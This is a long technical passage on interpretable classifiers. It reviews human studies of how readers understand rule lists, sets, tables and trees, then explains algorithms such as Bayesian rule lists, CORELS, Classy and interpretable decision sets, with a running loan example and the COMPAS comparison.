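A cleaner experiment would give two groups of readers the same classifier in different forms, such as the three-line list and the four-rule set for the loans. With longer lists, this design could favour the list, because the equivalent set might have dozens of rules. A second experiment would compare the best list with the best set at equal accuracy, to show which form works better when the rules for each are learned separately.

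### Length, new concepts and repeated terms

Two later studies changed one property of a rule set at a time. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 452 who passed a practice test. Participants checked whether a recommendation agreed with handwritten rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew.

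*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger study by much of the same team. The researchers recruited 900 people, analysed the answers of 367 and added two tasks. In one, participants made the recommendation themselves. In the other, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation suited it.

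The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers. The first number in each cell is for food and the second for medicine.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more term in each line's outcome | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
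| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
| Input conditions repeated once more | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |

A new concept is a named combination of conditions that other lines use. One set, for example, defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then used "windy" in a later rule. Participants were faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time, although both teams had expected named concepts to save time. A lender would probably do better to write "missed a payment and no settled job" in full than to define "unstable borrower" and refer back to it.

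Repeating conditions added at most 2.4 seconds, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the four experiments that varied repetition. Lage and colleagues concluded that designers should worry less about keeping rules separate, which they equated with reducing repetition, and more about length and new concepts.

Overlap and repetition are different, so that conclusion goes too far. The rules "if M, default" and "if J and I, repay" share no features but conflict on 12 loans, while "M and not J" and "M, J and not I" share two features and never overlap. Two rules are certain to be disjoint only if they test some feature in incompatible ways, or if background knowledge rules out the cases that would satisfy both. The experiments show that this repetition adds little difficulty for readers, which favours disjoint rules, but they did not measure how readers deal with conflicting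 rules.

The time added by extra lines matters more for the choice of form. At the estimated one to four seconds per line, turning a five-rule list into a set of 31 rules would delay each answer by roughly 25 to 100 seconds. This is a rough guide, since neither team tested more than ten lines and people may learn to skim a longer set.

The changes had little effect on accuracy, and Lage and colleagues found no significant effect. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mostly led to slower answers. A reader under time pressure might make more mistakes instead.

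### Tables, trees and weights

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared the three forms on a credit-scoring problem. A decision table gives a prediction for each combination of conditions, as the eight-row loan table does. Lage and colleagues report that users preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them, but that a 1992 study by Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues found a preference for trees over tables.

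A decision table has no hidden negations, ties or gaps, because every case belongs to exactly one row. But each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of rows unless the designer can merge some of them, so tables are a serious alternative mainly for models with few features.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared rules, in the form of decision trees with a depth of two or three, with weights, which show how much each feature adds to a score. The 340 participants tried to predict how a neural network would classify mushrooms or wines from six features. Both kinds of explanation were surrogates that agreed with the network on 90% of cases, so someone who followed them perfectly would have scored only 90%.

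Participants predicted 79% of the mushroom outputs and 75% of the wine outputs correctly when they could see the tree, and 64% of each when they had to rely on memory. Hiding the weights made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants predicted mushroom outputs better with the tree than with the weights when they could see the explanation (79% against 66%), but they predicted wine outputs better with the weights when they worked from memory (72% against 64%). The researchers suggest that the weights suited the wine data because its patterns were closer to linear.

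Participants also tried to change the network's output by altering one feature, and they found this harder than prediction. For wine, they succeeded 27% of the time with rules and 44% with weights. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference between the two.

These results suggest that an organisation should keep rules visible to the people who use them. They also weaken the assumption that rules are the best way to tell a refused applicant what to change. However, the results concern trees, so they don't show whether a list or a set is easier to remember.

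### What a reader test should ask

A test that compares forms of rules needs questions hard enough to distinguish them, and participants from the profession that will use the rules. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared a short formula with three simpler rules derived from it, using loan and fraud data. Participants were asked how a given feature affected the prediction, and 92–100% of their answers were correct for all four forms. Their preferences differed by profession. In 57% of assessments, people who worked in finance or risk chose a rule that gave only the direction of each effect, while AI researchers chose rules based on points in 72%.

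People can predict a model's decisions well and still misunderstand how it makes them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted parts of a graph. Some who predicted well misdescribed the pattern behind its decisions. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. The study didn't use rules, but its results are a good reason to ask readers both to predict and to explain a model's decisions, rather than rely on their ratings of their own understanding.

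*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) made a similar distinction in an experiment on the layout of an 18-rule set. Participants estimated a prediction in one task and described the cases that receive it in another. *Editable XAI* (2026) screened participants with statements about a rule, some of which used "all" or "only". Such statements can detect readers who take "if" to mean "only if".

For the loan list at the start, a test could include these questions:

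| Question | Correct answer | Mistake it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| A borrower has a missed payment, a settled job and a low income. What does the list predict? | Default | Applying a rule when only some of its conditions hold |
| A borrower has a missed payment and a settled job. Is "default" certain? | No, it depends on income | Reading rule 2 without rule 1 |
| Which borrowers does the list refuse? | Those with a missed payment who lack a settled job or a high income | Leaving out a hidden negation |
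| Do only borrowers with a high income get loans? | No, a clean record is enough | Reading "if" as "only if" |
| A borrower with a missed payment, a settled job and a low income wants a loan. Which single change would be enough? | A high income or a clean record | Changing a feature that doesn't affect the result |

For a rule set, the test should also include a case that meets two conflicting rules and a case that meets none, because these are the situations in which sets are hardest to use. If people will have to work from memory, they should answer some of the questions after the rules are hidden.

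A test with readers should also control wording and order. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) warns that readers can misinterpret "and", give more weight to what they see first and pay too little attention to how many cases support a rule. The rules in an unordered set still appear in some order on the page, so the test should vary that order between readers. It should also show how many cases each rule covers if the finished explanation will do so.

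Imaginary aliens are useful for testing whether people can follow rules, because participants have no prior knowledge of them to rely on. But the doctors in the pneumonia project needed prior knowledge to question the asthma rule. To test whether a form of model helps people notice faulty rules, researchers would have to plant a rule like that one among sound rules, show the model to doctors and count how many object to it.

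## Learning a decision list

Unlike Rivest's method, later methods for learning decision lists tolerate errors on the training examples, so they can handle the 100 loans. Most of them turn the features into yes/no conditions, collect combinations of conditions that cover enough cases, then select and order some of these combinations. Selecting and ordering the combinations is by far the hardest step. With 100 candidate combinations, there are about nine billion possible lists of up to five rules, not counting the choice of which class each rule predicts.

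### From features to candidate rules

A numerical feature such as age must be converted into conditions before a list can be learned, and the list can use only the cut-offs in those conditions. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) splits age at 50, 60, 70 and 80. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) replaces the three age bands in some criminal records with five, which are narrower for young people. The learned lists relied on the new narrow bands.

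Next, a mining program finds every combination of conditions that covers a minimum share of the cases and stays within a set length. The search is fast because adding a condition can never make a combination cover more cases, so once a combination falls below the minimum, the program can skip all longer versions of it. Letham and colleagues required each combination to cover at least 10% of the cases and allowed at most two conditions, which left about 2,200 candidates from the possible combinations of over 4,000 medical features.

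The three loan features allow 26 combinations, counting negations such as "not J". Requiring each combination to cover at least 20 loans leaves 17. This removes "M and not I", which covers 18 loans and is the second rule of the first loan list. The removal does no harm here, because the equivalent list "if J and I, repay; else if M, default; else repay" uses only the remaining combinations.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) object in *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT* that mining rules in advance can miss rules that are useful only at a particular position in the list. For example, 25 of the 48 borrowers who meet the condition "not J" (no settled job) repaid, so the condition looks useless by itself. But after an earlier rule has covered everyone with a clean record, 20 borrowers without a settled job remain, and 16 of them defaulted.

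A filter that keeps only informative rules would discard "not J", but a filter based on cover would keep it. Angelino and colleagues prove that a minimum cover can't exclude any rule in their best list if the minimum is no higher than the complexity penalty λ. The limit on the number of conditions has no such guarantee.

### Greedy learning

A greedy learner adds whichever rule looks best at the moment, removes the cases it covers and repeats. Yu and colleagues trace the approach to Michalski's AQ algorithm of 1969, which built rules for one class that covered no examples of the other. CN2, which Clark and Niblett published in 1989, made the idea practical for noisy data. It builds up a rule one condition at a time, keeps several promising partial rules instead of one, and accepts a rule if the cases it covers belong to one class more often than chance would explain.

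RIPPER, which Cohen published in 1995, is still a standard baseline. It grows each rule on part of the data, then uses the rest to prune conditions that don't help on new cases. Once the rules are complete, it tries to improve each one in turn.

In the loan example, the choice of first rule can prevent later rules from reducing errors. Suppose that each rule may have only one condition. "If M, default; else repay" and "if not M, repay; else default" make identical predictions, with 27 errors, so a learner that compares only error counts may start with either. After "if M, default", only borrowers with a clean record remain. Most borrowers in each of their four rows repaid, so no further rule can reduce the number of errors. After "if not M, repay", the 40 borrowers with a missed payment remain, and adding "if not J, default" and "if not I, default", followed by "else repay", reduces the errors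 to 21.

A learner that only adds rules to the end of the list can't correct a poor first rule, because later rules apply only to cases that earlier rules don't cover. RIPPER's final revision can repair a bad rule, but it changes rules one at a time, so it may miss improvements that require changing several together.

Letham and colleagues tested two standard greedy decision-tree programs on finished games of noughts and crosses, where the task is to say whether X has won. There are exactly eight winning lines, so a perfect tree exists, but the programs reached only 90% and 94% accuracy. The researchers' own method found all eight lines and made no errors.

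Some greedy methods did well on the same task. In *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, Proença and van Leeuwen (2019) measured 98% for both RIPPER and their own greedy learner. A faster successor to Letham and colleagues' method scored only 81%, which Proença and van Leeuwen attribute to settings that penalised lists too strongly for departing from the expected length.

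### Bayesian rule lists

Letham and colleagues search over whole lists, so no rule is final until the search ends. Their method, Bayesian rule lists, first gives every possible list a prior probability, which doesn't depend on the recorded outcomes. The prior works like a recipe for writing a list at random:

1. Draw the number of rules from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with an average that the user chooses.
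2. For each rule, draw the number of conditions from a second Poisson distribution with its own average.
3. Pick an unused candidate with that number of conditions, giving each the same chance.

The method then updates the prior with the data:

p(list given data) ∝ p(data given list) × p(list).

With two classes, each rule, including the default rule, contributes a factor of a! b! / (a + b + 1)! to p(data given list), where a and b are the numbers of cases it decides from each class. This factor is larger when most of the cases belong to one class. Each rule also gives a probability, not just a predicted class. The first loan rule decides 20 loans, 16 of which ended in default, so its estimated risk of default is (16 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 77%. Without the added counts, a rule that decided only a few cases, all of one class, would give a probability of 0% or 100%.

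There are too many lists to score them all, so the method takes a random walk through them. Each step proposes moving, adding or removing a rule. The method usually accepts a change that makes the list more probable and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable, so it can abandon a poor first rule. Letham and colleagues ran three walks from different random starts until their results agreed, which usually took 50,000 steps. To get a single readable list, they looked at the visited lists whose length and number of conditions per rule were close to the average, and chose the most probable.

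They applied the method to 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Of these patients, 14% had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. Doctors commonly estimate this risk with the CHADS₂ score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. The researchers set the prior mean to three rules with one condition each, so that the list would be about as simple as the score.

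The first rule in one resulting list assigns a 59% risk to patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side of the body. The next rules cover patients with other signs of an earlier stroke (48%) and those who have had a "mini-stroke" (24%). Patients over 70 whom no rule covers have a risk of 9%.

| Model | AUC | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bayesian rule list | 0.756 | 21 minutes |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | none |
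| CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a longer version of the score | 0.677 | none |
| Two greedy decision trees | 0.704 each | 3 and 13 minutes |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 3 seconds |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 699 minutes |
| Average over all sampled lists | 0.775 | 21 minutes |

The comparison with CHADS₂ favours the list because the list was trained on data from the same database as the test patients, while CHADS₂ was a fixed score calibrated on 1,733 other patients. But the greedy trees had the same advantage as the list and still did worse than CHADS₂, so the list's better search probably helped. Averaging over many lists matched the random forest, but the result was no longer readable as a single list.

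### CORELS: finding the best list and proving it

A random walk can find a good list, but it can't show that no better one exists. Angelino and colleagues wanted that proof because courts were using the proprietary COMPAS score on the assumption that no readable model would be accurate enough. Their algorithm, CORELS, finds the list with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × (number of rules),

where the default rule doesn't count. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must remove more than one error per 100 cases to be worth adding. The user sets λ in advance.

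CORELS uses branch and bound, a method that rules out large groups of solutions without examining each one. It works with prefixes, which are lists that don't yet have a default rule:

1. Start with the empty prefix and record the score of predicting the most common class for everyone.
2. Take a prefix from the queue and add each unused candidate to the end in turn. Each rule predicts the majority class of the cases it decides.
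3. Calculate a lower bound for each new prefix, which is the errors it has already made, as a share of all cases, plus λ for each of its rules.
4. If the bound is no lower than the best score so far, discard the prefix and every list that begins with it.
5. Otherwise, add a default rule, record the score if it is a new best, and put the prefix in the queue.
6. Stop when the queue is empty.

Step 4 is safe because later rules decide only the cases the prefix leaves undecided. They can't correct its errors, and each one adds λ. As Ferry and colleagues point out, the order in which CORELS takes prefixes from the queue can change how long the search takes, but not the final score.

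### CORELS on the loan table

With λ = 0.01, a list with no rules predicts "repay" for everyone and scores 0.35. The best of the 26 possible first rules is "if M and not J, default", which leaves 23 errors and scores 0.23 + 0.01 = 0.24. Adding "else if M and not I, default" reduces the errors to 21, so the two-rule list scores 0.21 + 0.02 = 0.23.

The search can discard every list that starts with "if I, default". Of the 56 borrowers with a high income, 43 repaid, so the first rule alone adds 0.43 + 0.01 = 0.44 to the objective. CORELS wouldn't try this rule, since it would assign the majority class, "repay", to those borrowers.

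The prefix "If I, repay" is harder to discard. It makes 13 errors, so its basic bound is only 0.14. But any list must make the same prediction for all borrowers in the same row of the loan table, so it misclassifies at least the smaller outcome group in each row. The 44 borrowers without a high income are in four rows, whose smaller groups contain 1, 3, 5 and 3 borrowers, so any continuation must make at least 12 more errors. This raises the bound to 0.26, and CORELS can discard this prefix too. Angelino and colleagues call the tighter bound the equivalent points bound.

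Another bound lets CORELS discard prefixes that contain the same rules in a worse order. "If J and I, repay; else if M, default" and "if M, default; else if J and I, repay" cover the same 58 borrowers, so they leave the same 42 for later rules. The first order makes 11 errors on the 58, and the second makes 17. The first will therefore have fewer errors in total whatever rules come next, so CORELS keeps only that one. A prefix of five rules has 120 possible orders, and CORELS needs to keep only one of them.

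The penalty gives two further bounds. Extending a prefix adds at least λ to the penalty, so CORELS can discard all extensions of a prefix if its bound plus λ reaches the best score so far. Each rule in an optimal list must classify at least a share λ of all cases correctly, because otherwise removing it would improve the score. This minimum is one borrower in the loan example and 32 people for 6,217 defendants with λ = 0.005.

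When the search ends, these bounds certify that the best list found is optimal. For the loans, every list makes at least 21 errors, so a list with two rules can't score below 0.23, and a list with three or more can't score below 0.24. The empty list and the one-rule lists don't score below 0.24 either. The two-rule list is therefore optimal, although other two-rule lists tie with it.

The certificate applies only to the training data, the available candidates and the chosen λ. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on new borrowers or rule out a better list that uses a different cut-off for "high income".

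### The COMPAS comparison

The three-rule list that Rudin cited against COMPAS came from CORELS. Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would be charged with a new crime within two years. They split the data into ten parts and repeatedly learned from nine and tested on the tenth. With λ = 0.005, this list was typical of seven of the ten runs:

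1. If aged 18–20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Else if aged 21–22 with two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Else if more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Else predict no new charge.

The other three runs added a rule for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. The lists averaged 66.5% accuracy on the test data, against 66.0% for COMPAS. Each figure varied by almost two percentage points between tests, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. When restricted to age and prior offences, CORELS found the same list in all ten runs, and that list was about as accurate as the others.

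The result is good evidence that COMPAS's long questionnaire added little accuracy for these defendants. But neither model was very accurate, since predicting "no new charge" for everyone would be right about 54% of the time. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, and the comparison counted 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge, so it tested one cut-off and not how well the full scale ranks people. The lists also had the advantage of being learned from the same county's records.

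Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the list has high fidelity to COMPAS. Two models with error rates of 33.5% and 34% could in principle disagree in about two thirds of cases, if they were never wrong about the same person.

The list and COMPAS both wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, the disparity that had made COMPAS controversial. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history could explain this, because Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and to have more recorded crimes. They also warn against using CORELS lists to make policy, because the lists are not causal models and don't account for how much harm different errors do.

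Searching for the best list did not clearly improve accuracy either. On the COMPAS data, CORELS and eight other learning methods, including RIPPER, greedy trees and random forests, showed no statistically significant differences in accuracy. CORELS added a proof that no other list built from the same candidates scored better on the training data.

### Choosing a list by description length

Proença and van Leeuwen let the data determine how long the list should be. They imagine sending someone the recorded classes of all the cases, when the recipient already knows the features. The sender can first transmit a decision list, which makes the classes cheaper to encode. The best list minimises

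bits for the list + bits for the classes given the list.

A rule is worth adding only if it saves more bits on the classes than it takes to write down. The length of a rule in bits depends on how many conditions it has and how many were available to choose from. The number of bits for the classes is the negative base-2 logarithm of the same p(data given list) that Bayesian rule lists use. This method, called Classy, also handles more than two classes. In one example, it sorted 101 animals into seven classes with four rules, using 31 bits for the list and 110 for the classes.

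The three approaches give different results for the loans. The table compares three lists, using λ = 0.01 for CORELS and the averages from the stroke study for the Bayesian prior. The probabilities are relative to the second list.

| List | Errors | CORELS score | Relative probability | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If M, default; else repay | 27 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 91.1 bits |
| If M and not J, default; else repay | 23 | 0.24 | 1 | 92.2 bits |
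| If M and not J, default; else if M and not I, default; else repay | 21 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 97.8 bits |

Each method selects a different list. The second rule of the longest list decides only eight loans, five of which ended in default. CORELS includes this rule because it removes two errors and adds a penalty equivalent to one. Under description length, the rule saves 3 bits in encoding the classes but takes almost 9 bits to encode. With a per-rule penalty λ above 0.02, CORELS would also select the one-rule list. A certificate of optimality therefore shows which list has the best score, but not whether the score requires the right amount of evidence for a rule.

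Classy is greedy, so it doesn't guarantee the shortest description. To avoid bad early choices, it picks the rule that saves the most bits per case covered rather than the most in total. In the loan example, splitting borrowers on M alone saves the most bits in total, and one rule that does this is "if M, default", the dead end described earlier. The rule "if M and not J, default" saves the most per borrower covered. Choosing rules by the saving per case gave a higher AUC on 15 of 17 datasets.

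On those datasets, Classy was about as accurate as RIPPER and one of the two greedy tree programs. It usually needed fewer conditions and had no penalty to tune. It is faster than the Bayesian or exact methods because it never reconsiders a rule, and this lets it handle far more candidates.

### Learning from a sample of a large dataset

With millions of cases, even scoring one list takes time. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, draw a random sample, run CORELS on it and use the resulting list for the whole dataset. They prove how large the sample must be to ensure, with a chosen probability, that

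score of the list found ≤ best possible score + ε × max(best possible score, θ).

The user chooses ε and θ, and both scores refer to the full dataset. The required sample size grows with the number of rules and conditions allowed, and only slowly with the number of features. It doesn't depend on the size of the full dataset. For lists of up to five single-condition rules on 100 features, with ε = 0.5, θ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 18,000 cases.

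The guarantee is tight only when a very accurate list exists. With these settings, if the best possible score is 0.04, the list found will score at most 0.065. If the best possible score is 0.20, the list found could score as high as 0.30, and that gap could separate a useful list from a poor one. In Pellegrina and Vandin's experiments, the loss was far smaller than the guarantee allowed.

Their method was up to about 100 times faster than CORELS on the full data. Two of the eight datasets were already large, with 5 million and 11 million cases, but the researchers enlarged the other six by copying every case 100 or 200 times. The copies add work for CORELS but no information, so the speed-up on those six overstates what a user with the original data would gain.

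### What remains slow

The studies differ in their computers and goals, so the table shows the scale of each task and is not a race between methods.

| Study | Cases | Candidate rules | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letham and colleagues, stroke | 12,586 | about 2,200 | 21 minutes |
| Angelino and colleagues, new charges | 6,907 | 122 | about 1 minute |
| Angelino and colleagues, weapons found in police stops | 29,595 | 46 | 0.6 seconds to 27 minutes, depending on λ |
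| Proença and van Leeuwen, largest dataset | 48,842 | about 7,200 | under 10 minutes |
| Pellegrina and Vandin, largest dataset | 11,000,000 | 531 | up to about 100 times faster than CORELS across the datasets |

Exact methods are limited more by the number of candidate rules and the length of the list than by the number of cases. According to *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022), the work CORELS does grows exponentially with the maximum list length in the worst case. A smaller λ also increases the work, because it allows longer lists and makes prefixes harder to discard. For the police stops, reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.0025 increased the average run time from 70 seconds to 27 minutes.

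Most of that time is spent proving that the list is the best one. On the COMPAS data, CORELS typically found the best list in about a second and needed about a minute to certify it. A user who stops early will therefore often have the best list without knowing it. The bounds make the proof possible. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules on these data would take 21 million years. When they switched off the equivalent points bound, the program ran for more than two hours and reached its memory limit before finishing.

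The proof may be hard to finish when many relevant features are strongly correlated, since many different prefixes then have similar scores. Yu and colleagues note that the original CORELS tests used no more than 28 yes/no features and 189 candidate rules. Their alternative translates the whole problem into a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. The solver builds the rules as it searches, so none have to be mined in advance, and it minimises the total number of conditions and predictions instead of the number of rules. This avoids treating two rules of 80 conditions each as simpler than four rules of ten, but it gives the solver a larger space to search.

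Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for a related kind of optimisation problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware, but in 2026 they still describe scale as an important challenge. Extra requirements can also make the search harder. In a falling rule list, for example, the estimated risk must decrease from each rule to the next, so that the people at highest risk come first. Some of the bounds in CORELS don't hold for such lists. *Falling Trees* (2026) still used a random tree search from 2018 to find falling rule lists, and its authors knew of no method for finding all the near-optimal ones.

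Whether an exact search is worth the extra time depends on what the user needs. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) observes that greedy methods often prove optimal or nearly optimal when the optimum can be calculated, and the COMPAS results are consistent with that. Pellegrina and Vandin found that their lists were better than those from RIPPER and a Bayesian method, and they warn that the gap can be substantial on difficult problems. A lender who only wants a usable list can start with a greedy method. A regulator who wants to know whether any short list could match a secret model also needs the lower bound, because a greedy method can miss such a list even when one exists.

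## Learning a small rule set with little overlap

Lakkaraju and colleagues made low overlap part of the learning objective so that each rule in a set would be easier to read on its own. Their method, interpretable decision sets, first finds the combinations of conditions that cover at least 1% of the cases. It then pairs each combination with each class and selects a subset of the resulting rules.

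### The seven terms of the 2016 objective

The method scores a rule set on seven properties. In the table, n is the number of mined combinations, N is the number of cases and L is the largest number of conditions in any combination.

| Aim | Score |
|---|---|
| Few rules | n − number of rules |
| Short rules | L × n − total number of conditions |
| Little overlap within a class | N × n² − cases shared by each pair of rules for the same class |
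| Little overlap between classes | N × n² − cases shared by each pair of rules for different classes |
| Every class described | number of classes with at least one rule |
| Precision | N × n − wrongly classified cases in each rule's cover |
| Recall | number of cases that at least one rule classifies correctly |

Each term has its own weight, and the method looks for the set with the highest weighted total. The constants, such as N × n², don't affect which set is best. They keep the scores non-negative, which the search method requires. As printed, the third formula also pairs each rule with itself, which would penalize a rule for its own cover. This is probably an error, so the calculations below count only pairs of different rules.

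The table below shows how the terms trade off in the loan example. Every term has a weight of 1 and the constants are left out, so the empty set scores 0. Errors are counted with "repay" as the default class and F1 scores as the tie-breaker.

| Rule set | Correctly covered | Wrongly covered | Overlap | Score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If M, default; if J and I, repay | 50 | 20 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
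| If M and not J, default; if M and not I, default; if not M, repay | 70 | 19 | 10 | 35 | 21 |
| If M, default; if not M, repay | 73 | 27 | 0 | 44 | 27 |
| If M and not J, default; if not M, repay; if M, J and I, repay | 74 | 18 | 0 | 49 | 23 |

For the last set, the score is 74 correct cases plus 2 classes, minus 18 wrongly covered cases, 3 rules and 6 conditions. The most accurate set ranks only third. Its two rules for "default" share ten loans, and each shared loan lowers the score as much as a wrongly covered one, although both rules predict the same class. A user who doesn't mind such overlap can give the overlap term a lower weight.

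The highest-scoring set has no rule for the eight borrowers with a missed payment, a settled job and a low income. A rule predicting default for them would be right about five and wrong about three, which would add two to the score, but the penalty for the rule and its three conditions would be four. The third rule changes no prediction, because the default class is already "repay". It still raises the score, because the objective gives points for describing cases as well as for classifying them.

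### Diminishing returns and the local search

The objective is submodular, which means that a rule never adds more to a set's score than it would add to the score of a subset. For example, "if J and I, repay" correctly covers 26 loans when it is the first rule. After "if not M, repay", it adds only 9, because the other 17 already have a correct rule. A new rule can also lose more to overlap in a larger set, because it can share cases with more rules. The objective is also non-monotone, which means that adding a rule can lower the score.

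Finding the best set is NP-hard, but for non-negative submodular scores there are methods that guarantee a fixed fraction of the best score. Lakkaraju and colleagues use one called smooth local search:

1. Start with an empty working set A, and estimate the best score by scoring a random half of all possible rules.
2. For each rule, estimate its average effect on the score of random sets. These sets include each rule in A with probability 2/3 and every other rule with probability 1/3.
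3. Add a rule to A if its average effect is above a threshold, or remove one if its effect is far enough below zero. The threshold is 2/K² of the estimated best score, where K is the number of possible rules. After any change, return to step 2.
4. When no rule passes either test, draw the final set at random, with probabilities that depend on A.

The method runs the search twice, with different probabilities in the final draw, and keeps the better result. That result's expected score is at least about two fifths of the best possible score.

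### Why the two-fifths guarantee is empty

That guarantee sounds useful, but the constants make it almost meaningless. The following calculation, which is not in the 2016 paper, uses 100 mined combinations, 1,000 cases, two classes, at most three conditions per rule and weights of 1. The empty set scores

100 + 300 + 10,000,000 + 10,000,000 + 0 + 100,000 + 0 = 20,100,400.

Adding rules can raise only the terms for classes and recall, by at most 2 and 1,000 respectively. No set can therefore score more than 1,002 above the empty set, which already has over 99.99% of the best possible score. A guarantee of reaching 40% of that best score does not rule out the empty set as a result.

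A larger weight on recall could in principle fix this. If that weight is w, the best score is at most 20,100,402 + 1,000w, and two fifths of this exceeds the empty set's score only when w is above about 30,000. Correctly covering one more case would then add as much to the score as removing 30,000 conditions, so the objective would hardly favour simple rules. Dropping the constants doesn't help either, because scores could then be negative and the guarantee would no longer apply.

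The constants also affect the search. With two classes there are 200 possible rules, so the threshold in step 3 is about 2 × 20,000,000 / 200² = 1,000. A new rule can raise the score by at most 999, and a typical rule adds far less, so the working set A would stay empty. One of the two final draws includes each rule outside A with probability 1/3 and would contain about 67 random rules, while the other includes every rule outside A and would contain all 200.

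Other weights would give different results, and the code that Lakkaraju and colleagues released also includes a deterministic search. Their learned sets were small, with 12 rules for the medical data, but the guarantee can't explain that. The tuning is a more likely explanation, because on validation data they accepted only weights that gave at most 15 rules, an overlap of at most 0.10 and at most 15% of cases without a rule.

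### How much overlap remained

The learned rules overlapped. A tie-break or the default decided between 14% and 22% of cases. On the medical data, 13% of cases matched no rule and the reported overlap was 0.09. These add up to 22%, which suggests that 0.09 is the share of cases covered by more than one rule, although the paper defines overlap as an average over pairs of rules.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also removed parts of the objective to see what each contributed on the medical data.

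| Objective | Overlap | Conditions per rule | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven terms | 0.09 | 3.2 | 12 |
| Without the overlap terms | 0.16 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Without the terms for few and short rules | 0.04 | 6.9 | 14 |
| Without the term for describing every class | 0.01 | 3.1 | 10 |

The overlap terms reduced overlap by almost half. In the third row, the rules were twice as long and overlapped less, which suggests that short rules and little overlap are competing aims. Removing the term for describing every class nearly eliminated overlap, but left the set without a rule for one rare blood cancer. These figures come from one dataset and a partly random search, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

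### What the PyIDS reimplementation found

*PyIDS* (Filip and Kliegr, 2019) reimplements the method because the released code was slow and could not apply a learned set to new cases. It stores the cover and overlap of the rules instead of recalculating them for each set it tries. On the iris data, a small standard dataset of flower measurements, training with 35 candidate rules took about four seconds, several orders of magnitude faster than the original code.

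The new version still did not scale to large datasets. The 2016 datasets are not public, so Filip and Kliegr tried open datasets of similar size and found that both programs needed too much computation to be practical. This conflicts with the 2016 report that the method could handle hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes. Filip and Kliegr could not explain the discrepancy, but they suspected that the programs evaluated the objective too many times.

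Later researchers have had mixed success running the 2016 method. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Decision Rule Sets*, could not run it on most of their 20 datasets. But Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, report results for it on 12 datasets, one with 145,028 cases.

Filip and Kliegr also found that repeated runs of the random search could return quite different sets, so a user who reran the program might get a different explanation of the same data. They found the weights hard to choose too, because the seven terms have very different scales. Giving "few rules" and "little overlap" the same weight doesn't make them equally important.

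### Bayesian rule sets

*A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) introduces Bayesian rule sets, which avoid conflicts by having rules for only one class. As with Bayesian rule lists, the user sets a prior that favours models of a preferred size and shape. The method then searches for the single set with the highest probability given the prior and the data. The paper uses it to predict how drivers respond to recommendations shown in a car.

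The same team described the search in an earlier paper, *Or's of And's for Interpretable Classification, with Application to Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (2015). One version adds or removes a whole rule at each step, and another adds or removes a single condition. Both use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. The program starts from three random sets and keeps the best result. In the 2017 paper, Wang and colleagues added bounds that save time by narrowing the search as it proceeds, but the user still gets an approximate answer, with no proof of how close it is to the best one.

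### Column generation: a bound on what was missed

Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, also write rules for one class, but their method can calculate how far a set might be from the best one. It minimises

missed cases of the class + wrongly covered cases, counted once for each rule that covers them.

The user sets a budget for complexity, and each rule uses one unit plus one for each condition. Suppose the lender writes rules for "default" with a budget of six. The rules "M and not J" and "M and not I" miss 14 defaults and wrongly cover 7 loans, one of them twice, so the loss is 14 + 8 = 22. With a budget of seven, the lender could replace the second rule with "M, J and not I", which would make the rules disjoint and reduce the loss to 21. The loss therefore discourages overlap only on loans that the rules wrongly cover.

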